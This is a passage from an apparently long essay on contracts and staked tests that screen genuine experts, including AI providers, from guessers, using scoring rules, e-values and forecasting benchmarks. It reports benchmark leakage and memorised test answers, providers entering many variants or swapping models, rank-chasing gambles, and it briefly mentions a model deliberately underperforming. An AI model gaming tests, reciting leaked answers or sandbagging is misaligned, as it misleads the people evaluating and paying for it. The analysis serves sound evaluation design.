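An advisor that believes the probability is *q* and reports *r* expects a squared error of (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), as explained earlier. Someone who reports *m* has an expected error of (*m* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) by the same formula. The uncertainty term *q*(1 − *q*) cancels, which leaves the advisor with an expected payment of

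*k* × [(*q* − *m*)² − (*r* − *q*)²] − *c*

Misreporting only makes the second square larger, so the advisor does best by reporting *r* = *q*, which gives him an expected payoff of *k*(*q* − *m*)² − *c*. The charlatan believes *m*, so he expects at most −*c*. If *d* is the distance from *m* to the nearest probability in the restricted set, every informed advisor expects at least *kd*² − *c*. Any entry fee *c* above zero and below *kd*² therefore attracts every informed advisor and keeps the charlatan out. When *m* is in the set, *d* is zero and no such fee exists.

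In the two-value example, *m* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3. With *k* = 10 and *c* = 0.5, informed advisors expect 10 × 0.09 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the charlatan expects −0.5, the same payoffs as in the bet. The method also extends to events with more than two outcomes. The extension relies on the fact that a report's expected Brier score falls short of the honest report's by the squared distance between the two, which *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) proves.

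This is one of many contracts that would work. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, describe them all. An honest advisor's expected payment, plotted against the probability it believes, must form a convex (bowl-shaped) curve, because the advisor picks the best of several reports and the expected payment from each report is a straight line. A contract screens if this curve is above zero at every probability in the restricted set and below zero at the prior average. The squared-error contract gives a smooth curve, and the bet gives a V with its point at 50 percent.

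Frongillo and Kash also prove that any payment rule that makes advisors report truthfully on a restricted set of probabilities extends to one that does so on the whole range. Ruling out some probabilities therefore helps only because the principal no longer has to pay advisors whose honest answer is one of those excluded.

### How wide the gap has to be

In theory the average can be very close to the restricted set, but screening then gets expensive. In the example with three possible chances, if 20 percent is twice as likely as each of the others, the average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 80 = 42.5 percent. That isn't one of the three, so screening is possible even with the 50 percent expert included.

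The distance *d* has fallen from 0.3 to 0.075, though, so its square is 16 times smaller. To offer the 50 percent expert the same 0.4 and the charlatan the same −0.5, the principal must raise *k* from 10 to 160. An advisor who honestly reports 80 percent now loses 74 if the event doesn't happen, compared with 4.4 before. An expert who knows the chance is 80 percent now expects to earn 22, so the principal also pays much more for the same information.

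A narrow gap also makes the contract sensitive to disagreement about the prior. The contract deters uninformed advisors only if they hold the prior the principal expects them to hold. A charlatan who thinks the average is 50 percent instead of 42.5 percent expects to earn 0.4 and signs. In the two-value example, a charlatan who wrongly believes the chance is 80 percent also signs.

### An expert who can go and find out

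The expert in the 2007 model knows the odds from the start and never learns any more. Whitmeyer and Zhang's expert starts with a belief about which of several theories is right. Each theory, which they call a "model", gives a probability for every outcome. The expert can also pay to investigate. A charlatan can't investigate, but he may start with the same belief.

A very simple contract pays the advisor a fee in advance, requires him to name an outcome he predicts will not happen, and charges him a penalty if it does. The 2025 version of the paper links this to Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by the data.

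The December 2026 version, *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, shows in Proposition 1 that if experts can't learn, no contract can screen out charlatans, as in the 2007 theorem. Even if experts can learn, any contract that every expert accepts will also attract charlatans with some beliefs. Theorem 1 shows that if learning is useful enough, there is a contract that every expert accepts and that a charlatan would reject under at least one belief.

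### The pilot study

In a version of the pilot-study example, a programme has a 75 percent chance of success under one theory and a 25 percent chance under the other. An expert can pay 1 to run a pilot, which has the same chance of success as the programme. Given the true theory, the outcomes of the pilot and the programme are independent. The principal pays a fee of 15.5, and the penalty is 32.

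A charlatan who considers the theories equally likely has a 50 percent chance of paying the penalty whichever outcome he names. His expected payoff is 15.5 − 16 = −0.5, so he declines the contract.

An expert with the same belief can run the pilot and rule out the opposite of its result. He pays the penalty only if the pilot and the programme turn out differently. Under either theory, the chance of this is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent. The expert expects 15.5 − 12 − 1 = 2.5, so he signs. Any other expert can do the same and expect at least 2.5, whatever he believes about the two theories.

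| Believed chance of success | Charlatan expects | Expert expects | Does the expert run the pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 51% | −0.2 | 2.5 | yes |
| 55% | 1.1 | 2.5 | yes |
| 60% | 2.7 | 2.7 | no |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | no |

A charlatan who thinks success is 60 percent likely rules out failure, expects 15.5 − 0.4 × 32 = 2.7 and signs. An expert with the same belief does the same, because at those odds the pilot costs more than the expert expects to gain from it, so the principal has hired an expert with no incentive to investigate.

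### Assumption A and the recipe for the contract

Theorem 1 depends on a condition that Whitmeyer and Zhang call Assumption A. It concerns the experts who are hardest to attract, those with the highest chance of paying the penalty if they don't investigate. The highest possible chance is denoted *α*, and is one half in the pilot example. Assumption A says that for some positive numbers *ε* and *η* and some finite cost *K*, every expert whose chance is within *η* of *α* can reduce it by at least *ε* through an investigation that costs no more than *K*.

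The principal first chooses a penalty *D* greater than *K*/*ε*. An investigation saves the expert at least *Dε*, so this penalty makes investigating worthwhile. The principal then sets the fee slightly below *Dα*, so that a charlatan whose chance of paying the penalty is *α* expects a loss. Experts whose chance is near *α* investigate and profit. The other experts already have a lower chance of paying, so they can accept without investigating if the fee is close enough to *Dα*.

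For the pilot, one can take *ε* = *η* = 1/16 and *K* = 1. The penalty must then be more than 16. If it is 32, any fee between 15 and 16 satisfies the recipe. A cap on penalties doesn't prevent this as long as the cap multiplied by *ε* is greater than *K*.

The minimum gain *ε* matters as much as the ability to learn. If some experts near even odds have nothing useful to investigate, they remain as hard to attract as in 2007, and any fee high enough to attract them also attracts the charlatan.

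### Weak screening is possible and strong screening is not

With a fee of 15.5 and a penalty of 32, the charlatan declines only if he thinks each outcome has a chance above 15.5/32, or about 48.4 percent. So the contract screens in the weak sense, but the beliefs at which he declines span only three percentage points. Strong screening would require him to decline at every belief.

The principal can widen the range by lowering the fee to 13. At even odds, the expert then expects 13 − 12 − 1 = 0, which is just enough to accept. Charlatans now decline if they put the chance of success between about 40.6 and 59.4 percent. Larger penalties, with the fee adjusted to match, move these limits towards 37.5 and 62.5 percent but never past them.

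Those limits are the odds the expert himself reaches after the pilot. After a successful pilot, an expert who started at even odds thinks success is 62.5 percent likely. A charlatan who believed this from the start faces the same gamble but hasn't paid for a pilot, so he expects to earn 1 more than the expert does. The argument works for any contract. If an expert expects to at least break even on average across his possible findings, at least one of those findings must leave him willing to take the contract. A charlatan who starts with the belief that finding would give the expert will take it too.

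How serious this is depends on what charlatans are like. In the 2025 version, the charlatan has no opinion and judges a contract by how he would do under the worst theory he can conceive of. In the pilot example, his best option under the contract is to toss a coin, which loses him 0.5 on average, so he declines. By the minimax argument in the previous section, a contract screens weakly if and only if it deters a charlatan this cautious. Such a contract can't be relied on to deter someone who is confident and wrong.

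Language models have often overestimated their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) let models accept or decline contracts to solve programming tasks, which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50 percent chance of being able to solve the next one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models chose roughly rationally given their stated estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted many tasks they then failed.

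Experience helped some of the models. Over a series of nine contracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective and was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. These are old models, and the newest in the test were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the experiment shows that it matters who signs the contract, because a provider with thousands of test results is less likely than its model to greatly overestimate the model's competence.

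### What the principal has to know

To set the penalty, the principal needs an upper limit on the cost of learning. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that no single contract works for every possible cost. In their example, an investigation costs *c* and fully reveals the right theory. Assumption A holds for any finite *c*. But any fixed contract limits what the expert can gain from learning, and if *c* exceeds that limit, he won't investigate. The contract then either attracts some charlatans at every belief or fails to attract some experts.

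The same recipe can keep out a charlatan who is able to learn something. If he can lower his chance of paying the penalty by at most *γ*, where *γ* is less than both *ε* and *η*, the recipe works with a penalty greater than *K*/(*ε* − *γ*) and a slightly lower fee. In the pilot example, suppose free research lowers the charlatan's chance of paying the penalty from 50 to 48 percent. At a fee of 15.5 he now expects 15.5 − 15.36 = 0.14, so he signs. Lowering the fee to 15.2 makes him decline again, and every expert still accepts. The charlatan's sources must be worse than the expert's at the particular task of avoiding the penalty, by a margin the principal can estimate, and not just less informative in general.

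Equal penalties also fail when the same outcome is less likely under every theory. Most hospital patients don't develop sepsis, so a charlatan can rule it out for everyone and rarely be penalized. The 2025 version deals with this by setting a different penalty for each outcome, but this requires the principal to know what the charlatan believes.

Suppose that 4 percent of patients develop sepsis. The hospital pays an advisor a fee of 95 but charges 2,400 for ruling out sepsis in a patient who develops it and 100 for ruling out "no sepsis" in a patient who stays well. An advisor who knows only the average rate expects to pay 0.04 × 2,400 = 96 or 0.96 × 100 = 96, and so loses 1 on average whichever outcome he rules out. Suppose also that a patient's record shows whether the risk is 2 percent, as it is for eight patients in nine, or 20 percent. An advisor who reads the record expects to pay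 48 for a low-risk patient and 80 for a high-risk one, or about 52 on average, and keeps about 43 before the cost of reading.

The advisor who quoted the average rate did best under a fixed fee with a Brier deduction, but he loses under this contract. The drawbacks are that the penalty for missed cases is 24 times as high as the one for false alarms, and that the hospital learns only which outcome the advisor ruled out.

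### Could an AI model with search tools qualify?

Neither theorem was written for AI models, so applying them to such models is an inference. A model that can search, read documents and run calculations looks a lot like Whitmeyer and Zhang's expert. It may at first have no more information about a question than a model without tools, but it can get more with modest resources.

There is good evidence that such research helps on average. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The models could search an archive of news published up to the date of each forecast. Access to research tools improved the Brier score of all 12. With tools, the average score also improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while forecasts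 without tools stayed about the same. (Lower is better. Most of these questions had several possible outcomes, so the scores aren't comparable with those given earlier.)

Assumption A requires a minimum gain for every expert near the point of greatest uncertainty, not just an average improvement. Research may be least useful on the most uncertain questions. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, tested nine fairly small open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions, retrieving posts from a Reddit archive. Retrieval improved the Brier score of eight of them, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. But the gains came mostly on events that Reddit users had already discussed with some substance. Where the archive held only speculation, retrieval made the forecasts worse.

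In the theory, investigating can't make an expert more likely to incur the penalty, because an expert who finds only rumours can ignore them. But an AI model that gives rumours too much weight may spend resources on an investigation that makes the penalty more likely. A principal could offer the contract only for kinds of question on which research has reliably helped, such as those with good documentation, but she would need past results to identify them.

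The comparison with the charlatan is a bigger obstacle. In *Forecast-Dojo*, every model did worse than the market, which scored 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model (lower is better). Anyone can look up a market price, so on questions like these a charlatan who copies it would on average beat an honest model that does its own research. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's terms, the charlatan's *γ* is at least as large as the expert's *ε*, and the recipe fails. A rival that connects a cheap model to a public search engine poses the same problem. The condition is easier to meet where the model has access to information that others don't, such as a hospital's patient records or a company's internal files.

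Low search costs help the principal because a smaller penalty is enough to motivate a search. If a search costs 10 cents and reduces the chance of a penalty by one sixteenth, a penalty of just over $1.60 makes the search worthwhile. A human consultant who charges $1,000 for the same improvement would need to face a penalty of more than $16,000. Low costs help only if the provider bears the penalty.

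The gap that Babaioff and colleagues require is less natural for forecasting, where an honest model may give almost any probability, including the average. It suits questions whose answers already exist somewhere. Suppose a law firm asks whether a court has overturned a judgment, and 10 percent of such judgments have been overturned. A model that finds the relevant ruling will give a probability close to 0 or 100 percent, while one that guesses will give 10 percent. The squared-error contract with *m* = 0.1 would easily separate the two.

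But a model that searches and finds nothing conclusive may also end up with an estimate of about 10 percent. If the provider must answer every question, these cases fill the gap again. If the provider can search before accepting or declining each question, it can decline these, and the firm loses only answers that would have given it no new information.

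## Running an entrance test with money at stake

The contracts in the previous section tie an advisor's pay to the event it advises on. Before relying on an advisor, a principal can also charge it to take a test made up of questions whose answers she already has. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) work out which payouts deter guessers. Their main example is a drug regulator, but the theorems apply to any test-taker who knows the quality of what they offer, cares about money and can decline to take part. An AI provider roughly fits this description.

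### When a 5 percent error rate is too high

Suppose a clinical trial costs a company $10 million, and the regulator approves 5 percent of useless drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to get back $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an 80 percent chance that an effective drug is approved, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be useless. Cutting the error rate to 0.5 percent would again deter companies with useless drugs from running trials.

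Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration rules. They assume that the trials cost $50 million and that the drug would earn $10 billion if approved. If the agency requires two successful trials, a company submitting a placebo expects to lose $44 million. If one success out of two is enough, the company expects to gain $444 million.

Whether a test deters guessers depends on how large the prize is relative to the cost of entering. A benchmark that costs an AI provider a few hundred dollars to run does little to deter guessers if a high score could win a large contract.

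### The condition on the payout

Let *S* be the stake, *Z* the test result and *f*(*Z*) the repayment. The repayment is never negative, so the advisor can't lose more than *S*. A guesser's expected profit is

E[*f*(*Z*)] − *S* = *S* × (E[*f*(*Z*)/*S*] − 1)

where E is the average over the results that guessing produces. Since *S* is positive, a guesser can't expect a profit exactly when E[*f*(*Z*)/*S*] is at most one. A non-negative quantity with this property is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that the advisor is not guessing. Guessers therefore can't profit if and only if the repayment per unit staked is an e-value. This has to hold for every way of guessing and for every contract on offer.

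A guesser may still get lucky, but because its average return is at most its stake, its chance of getting back 20 times the stake is at most one in 20. A cautious guesser has even less reason to enter than one that cares only about its average return.

Bates and colleagues also show that these contracts are the right choice for a principal who wants the best worst-case outcome and has no idea how many applicants are guessers. If guessers can profit from a contract, a large enough share of them will leave her worse off than if she had offered no contract.

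### Twenty questions

A hospital could build a test from its own records. It would take 20 pairs of past patients, each with one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, put each pair in random order, and ask the advisor which patient developed sepsis. An advisor that can't tell the patients apart will be right half the time on average, whatever its strategy.

The advisor stakes $1,000. The hospital multiplies the stake by 1.4 for each right answer and by 0.6 for each wrong one, and pays out the result.

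| Right answers | Repayment | Guesser's chance of doing at least this well | 70 percent advisor's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $175 | 59% | 98% |
| 12 | $952 | 25% | 89% |
| 13 | $2,222 | 13% | 77% |
| 14 | $5,184 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 16 | $28,226 | 0.6% | 24% |
| 18 | $153,676 | 0.02% | 3.5% |
| 20 | $836,683 | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

For a guesser, each question multiplies the stake by 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1 on average. The questions are independent, so the guesser's $1,000 is still $1,000 on average after all 20. For an advisor that is right 70 percent of the time, the average factor is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.16 per question. Over 20 questions, its stake grows to 1.16²⁰ ≈ 19.5 times its original size on average.

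The test is less appealing to weaker advisors than their average payouts suggest. An advisor that is right 60 percent of the time has an expected payout of 4.7 times its stake, but it needs at least 13 right answers to make a profit and will fall short 58 percent of the time. A cautious provider with a moderately good model may therefore decline to take the test.

The factors 1.4 and 0.6 are the informed advisor's chance of each result divided by the guesser's, 0.7/0.5 for a success and 0.3/0.5 for a failure. These factors make a 70 percent advisor's stake grow fastest in the long run. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses the same two success rates in a simulation.

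The hospital has to get the guesser's success rate right. If its own doctors can pick the right patient in 60 percent of pairs, an advisor that only matches them adds nothing, yet it expects to end with 4.7 times its stake in a test that assumes guessers are right half the time. To deter it, the hospital has to multiply the stake by 0.7/0.6 (about 1.17) after a right answer and by 0.3/0.4 (0.75) after a wrong one. A 70 percent advisor then expects only 2.3 times its stake, so the hospital needs more pairs to make the test equally attractive.

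Stopping while ahead doesn't help a guesser, because the next factor averages one whatever has happened so far. Chugg and colleagues prove that, when the principal pays at the end, guessers can't profit from any stopping rule if and only if the running repayment per unit staked is an *e-process*, meaning that it is an e-value no matter when the advisor stops.

For a test that lasts months, the principal can pay in instalments that she never takes back. A guesser's chance of ever multiplying its stake by *a* is at most 1/*a*. If the stake is $1,000, she could pay $1,600 when the running multiple of the stake first reaches 2, another $400 at 4 and another $800 at 8. A guesser's expected payment is then at most 1,600/2 + 400/4 + 800/8 = $1,000, which is no more than its stake.

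### Capping the payout

Few principals could afford to pay $837,000 on a $1,000 stake. They can't ignore the large payouts, though, because the advisor that is right 70 percent of the time gets more than 60 percent of its expected repayment from scores of 17 or more, which it reaches about one time in nine. If it doubts that the principal would pay, it has less reason to enter.

Suppose the principal caps the repayment at 17 times the stake. The cap can only lower payouts, so a guesser's average repayment can't rise above its stake, and it falls to 0.86 times the stake. The 70 percent advisor now expects 7.7 times its stake, so it still has good reason to take the test. Advisors that are right only 50 to 51 percent of the time would have made a small profit without the cap, but now they decline the test.

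Once there is a cap, an advisor that cares only about its average profit prefers an all-or-nothing test. Bates and colleagues prove this for a principal who accepts any payout rule that is an e-value. Here the advisor could propose a payout of 17 times its stake for 14 or more right answers and nothing otherwise. A guesser passes 5.8 percent of the time and gets back 0.98 times its stake on average, while the 70 percent advisor passes 61 percent of the time and gets back 10.3 times its stake. A larger prize requires a stricter test. With a prize of 17 times the stake, guessers can't be allowed to pass more than one time in 17.

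Instead of cash, the repayment can be a licence to earn up to a certain amount, which is how Bates and colleagues treat it. So a hospital could let a provider's score determine how much business the provider may do there.

### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem covers contracts that every informed expert would accept. Some informed experts would decline the entrance test. For example, a provider may have studied the records thoroughly and found that nothing in them separates the two groups of patients. That provider will be right half the time, so it expects to earn no more from the test than a guesser does.

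The proof doesn't carry over to the entrance test, because it requires an expert who can profit whatever odds Nature chooses, and in the test Nature can choose pairs that nobody can tell apart.

The principal also knows how often a guesser will be right, because she put the pairs in random order herself. She doesn't know this in the 2007 model, or when she uses the calibration tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass.

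### Providers that aren't sure how good their model is

Bates and colleagues assume that the advisor knows its own quality, though they acknowledge that drug companies rarely do. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) assumes only that the advisor has a private estimate of the chance that its product works. The principal offers a menu of tests, each with its own pass mark, prize and entry cost, and the advisor's choice reveals something about its estimate.

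Suppose a provider's model either gets 70 percent of pairs right or is no better than guessing. The hospital offers two versions of the 20-question test. The easier one costs $1,000 to enter and pays $5,000 for 13 or more right answers. The harder one costs $100 and pays $10,000 for 16 or more.

| Provider's estimate that its model works | Expected profit, easier test | Expected profit, harder test |
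|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2,541 | $2,043 |
| 20% | $299 | $422 |
| 0% | −$342 | −$41 |

The confident provider picks the easier test, the doubtful one picks the harder test because it costs little to try, and the one that knows its model is useless stays away. The hospital wants this outcome because a model that probably doesn't work should face a stricter test, since more of the passes would otherwise be due to luck.

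Shi and colleagues prove that a well-designed menu of tests can achieve the same error rates as a principal who knows every advisor's estimate, while costing hardly more than a single test. The proof uses the same mathematics as proper scoring rules. But providers choose from the menu based on their own estimates, so an overconfident provider will still choose the wrong test.

### Providers that exaggerate

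A principal may also want to know how good the advice is, for instance how many minutes per case an AI system saves. She could ask the provider for a figure and base the payout on it, but the obvious way to do this encourages the provider to exaggerate.

Without a cap on repayment, a provider that cares only about its average repayment would overstate its accuracy in the 20-question test. Suppose the provider names its own accuracy *p*, and the hospital multiplies the repayment by *p*/0.5 for each right answer and by (1 − *p*)/0.5 for each wrong one. If a provider whose model is right 70 percent of the time claims 100 percent, these factors become 2 and 0. Its average factor per question rises from 1.16 to 1.4, and its expected repayment rises from 19 to 837 times the stake. However, it gets nothing unless all 20 answers are right, which happens less than once in a thousand attempts.

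Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, studies this problem for measurements with an unknown amount of noise. If the provider also reports the amount of noise, it can profit from a useless product by understating that amount. Suppose the true improvement is zero and the true variance is 2, but the provider claims an improvement of 1 and a variance of 1. If payouts are based on likelihood ratios, the provider's expected payout is 1.65 times its stake.

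Ramdas's solution doesn't require anyone to know the variance. If the provider claims an improvement of *m* and the test measures *x*, the repayment per unit staked is

1 + *η* × [*K*(*x* − *m*) − *K*(*x*)]

where *K* is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero and *η* is a number between 0 and 1. The provider gains if the measurement lands closer to its claim than to zero, and loses if it lands closer to zero. If the measurement is normally distributed around the true improvement, the first curve pays most on average when *m* equals that improvement, however noisy the test is. A useless product has a true improvement of zero or less, which is always closer to zero than to a positive claim, so its provider expects a loss.

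The repayment is always between 1 − *η* and 1 + *η* times the stake, so on its own this contract pays much less than the 20-question test. Ramdas shows how to combine it with a payment that grows with the evidence and doesn't depend on the claim. The results assume that the provider makes its claim before a test it can't tamper with and cares only about its average payout.

### Questions the model has seen before

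All these guarantees depend on knowing how an uninformed advisor would score, which we no longer know if an AI model has memorised some of the answers. In the 20-question test, each leaked answer multiplies a guesser's expected repayment by 1.4, so ten leaked answers raise it to 29 times the stake.

Leaks are common in public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four openly available base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. After answering a test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the same test, in order and with their answers. It even reproduced a typing error. It recited 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, together with the official solutions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figure was 9 percent. Marking every recited item as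 wrong moved ERNIE from first place among the four models to last. (This is a harsh correction, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway.)

Recitation is strong evidence of a leak, but a model that recites nothing may still have seen the test. A lower score on slightly altered tasks also suggests a leak, though this evidence is weaker because the altered tasks may be harder. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8 percent of a set of programming tasks and 68 percent of the altered versions. A stronger sign is a model mentioning grading rules that were not in its instructions, which Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to do on 9 of 63 tasks.

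Forecasting tests can also leak their answers. Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often ask models about past events as if they were still in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways this can reveal the answers. A search engine restricted to old pages may return pages that someone has since updated, and a model may know about events after its official training cutoff. Sometimes a model can work out the answer from the fact that the question is being asked. If a model is asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and it knows that the testers already have the answer, it can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

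A fixed archive of documents prevents an AI from finding later information through search, but not from having learned it in training. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built such an archive for 1,417 questions from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, still appeared to use later knowledge.

A hospital's test is harder to prepare for than a public benchmark because the hospital's records are private. The hospital should still use each pair only once, because if the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider sees every question and can work on the answers before the next attempt.

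### Questions that stand or fall together

Multiplying the stake after each question is safe only if a guesser can't predict later results from earlier ones or get them all right with one lucky guess. Suppose all 20 questions depend on who wins an election, and the election is a coin toss. A guesser who picks a winner and answers accordingly has a 50 percent chance of a perfect score, and so gets back 418 times the stake on average.

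Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting benchmarks often have this weakness, because a few large events influence many of the questions. The sign is a forecaster that does very well in one period and badly in the next. They recommend testing over several periods that don't depend on the same event.

The principal can also split the stake equally among the questions and add up the repayments instead of multiplying them. A guesser then gets back the stake on average, however closely the questions are related, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent. But the largest possible repayment is only 1.4 times the stake, and a 70 percent advisor gets back 1.16 times the stake on average, so it's better to find independent questions.

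### Many entries and bets on first place

A provider can enter many versions of its model and publicise the best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 guessers took the 20-question test independently, there would be an 80 percent chance that at least one got 14 or more right.

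Charging a separate stake for every entry protects the principal's money, since each guesser still expects no profit, but it doesn't make a single pass among many entries any more convincing. The principal should therefore count all of a provider's entries and judge the provider on the average repayment per unit staked, which is itself an e-value. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (2026) studies the related problem of many agents competing for limited resources.

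Leaderboards create another problem because they reward rank. In the election example, if answers are graded by the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecaster says 50 percent throughout and scores 0.25. A forecaster that treats the result as certain scores 0 if it has picked the winner and 1 if it hasn't. Its average of 0.5 is twice as bad, but half the time it ranks first.

Some forecasters deliberately gamble to finish first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They don't know whether language models do the same, but even without deliberate gambling, if enough models with different biases enter, the winner will probably be one whose biases happened to match events. Paying for the score instead of the rank removes the incentive to gamble, and a second test on unrelated events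 will usually expose a lucky winner.

### A test that doesn't resemble the job

An advisor can pass an honest test and still be useless for the principal's purposes. Paleka and colleagues note that half the questions in one version of ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, came from a single database of armed conflicts. A high score on that version is weak evidence that an advisor can forecast mergers or lawsuits.

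The scoring rule can distort the comparison too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One that knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets about 0.10, and lower scores are better. A hospital that wanted help with rare conditions would therefore pick the wrong forecaster if it chose by Brier score.

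The best remedy is to draw test questions at random from the principal's own cases. If this isn't possible, she can compare test scores with how satisfied users are later. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses the gap between the two to measure score inflation in its simulations.

The model that takes the test also has to be the one that does the job. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. A provider might also switch to a cheaper model after winning the contract. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) addresses this with payments proportional to an e-value that the customer keeps updating, so the incentive survives even if the customer can leave at any time. Its contract design is one of the few results in this area developed specifically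 for AI. Putting a provider's money at stake doesn't guarantee that the model itself won't underperform deliberately, and that problem needs different treatment.

### Hiring on the strength of one prediction

Some principals can neither charge a stake nor pay by results. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) considers a politician who watches a forecaster during one election campaign and then decides whether to hire them for the next one. Good and bad forecasters both learn more as the election approaches, but good ones learn faster. Both want the job and will say whatever helps them get it.

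If the politician could see the forecaster's raw information, she would judge its consistency as well as its accuracy, because good information favors the same candidate more often. But anyone can fake consistency by repeating the same prediction. Deb and colleagues prove that, if her hiring rule involves no randomness, no method beats picking one date in advance, asking the forecaster then who will win, and hiring the forecaster if the answer turns out to be right.

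This is because she has very little to offer the forecaster. Every forecaster would make a report that led to a job whichever candidate won, and none would make a report that never led to a job. The remaining reports lead to a job only if one particular candidate wins, so choosing between them amounts to predicting the winner.

The date matters because waiting too long helps the bad forecaster catch up. Suppose each week brings a new piece of information that points to the true winner 80 percent of the time for a good forecaster and 60 percent for a bad one. After one week, their chances of predicting correctly are 80 and 60 percent. The gap is widest after five weeks, when their chances are 94 and 68 percent. After 25 weeks they are almost 100 and 85 percent, and the gap keeps shrinking.

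Deb and colleagues look for the best available screening, even if it is poor, which is a less ambitious goal than the one studied in the impossibility theorems. In this example, the best screening is poor. If good and bad forecasters are equally common, a correct prediction in week five raises the chance that the forecaster is good from 50 to 58 percent. Hiring at random with carefully chosen probabilities can do somewhat better when the campaign is long, but few employers would want to explain a random decision to an applicant.

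The theorem applies to forecasters in general and requires an outcome with only two possibilities. It also applies to an AI provider that cares only about winning the contract. The advice on timing may be easier to follow with an AI model, because the principal can choose the date afterwards and give the model an archive that ends in the right week, provided the model's training data end there too.

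## Deciding who pays when the advice is wrong

An AI model has no money, so its provider has to cover any stake or penalty, and there is a limit to what a provider can lose. The contract may set the limit, or the provider may run out of money. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can't pay a $50 million claim. Either way, limited liability can stop a contract from deterring guessers.

Suppose a contract pays an advisor 1 for a correct yes-or-no answer and charges it 0.5, the maximum possible penalty, for a wrong one. An advisor that guesses by tossing a coin expects to earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it accepts. The principal can't raise the penalty, so to deter the guesser she has to cut the payment for a correct answer to below 0.5. An advisor that is right 80 percent of the time then expects to earn less than 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If its research costs more than that, it declines,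 and no contract of this kind can attract it without also attracting the guesser.

If a guesser is right with probability *g* and can lose at most *L*, the prize has to stay below *L* × (1 − *g*)/*g*. This limit is very small when one answer is nearly always right. If a guesser can be right 99 percent of the time, the prize can't be more than about 1 percent of the largest possible loss.

### How a fund manager can imitate skill

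Investors have long paid fund managers a share of the gains and none of the losses. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can exploit this. In the paper's example, a man called Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4 percent, by at least 10 percentage points. He charges the customary 2 percent of the fund each year, plus 20 percent of any return above the 4 percent benchmark.

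Oz picks an event with a 10 percent chance of happening that year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells options that each pay $1 million if it happens, at their expected value of $100,000. The investors' money and the proceeds together can cover 111 options, and he keeps all the money in Treasury bills.

Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen and Oz owes the option holders nothing. The fund has grown to $115.5 million, and he collects $2 million in management fees and $2.3 million in performance fees. If the event does happen, the option holders take $111 million and the investors have about $4.5 million left. Oz has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected earnings over that time are more than $19 million. Before fees, his investors do about as well on average as they would have by buying Treasury bills themselves.

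The manager can use the same trick to imitate any record. To beat the benchmark by a factor *x* in one year, he makes fair bets that succeed with probability 1/*x* and wipe out the fund if they fail. His chance of matching a skilled manager's whole record is therefore 1 divided by the product of the yearly factors. The table gives this chance for three levels of skill.

| Return above the benchmark each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
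|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

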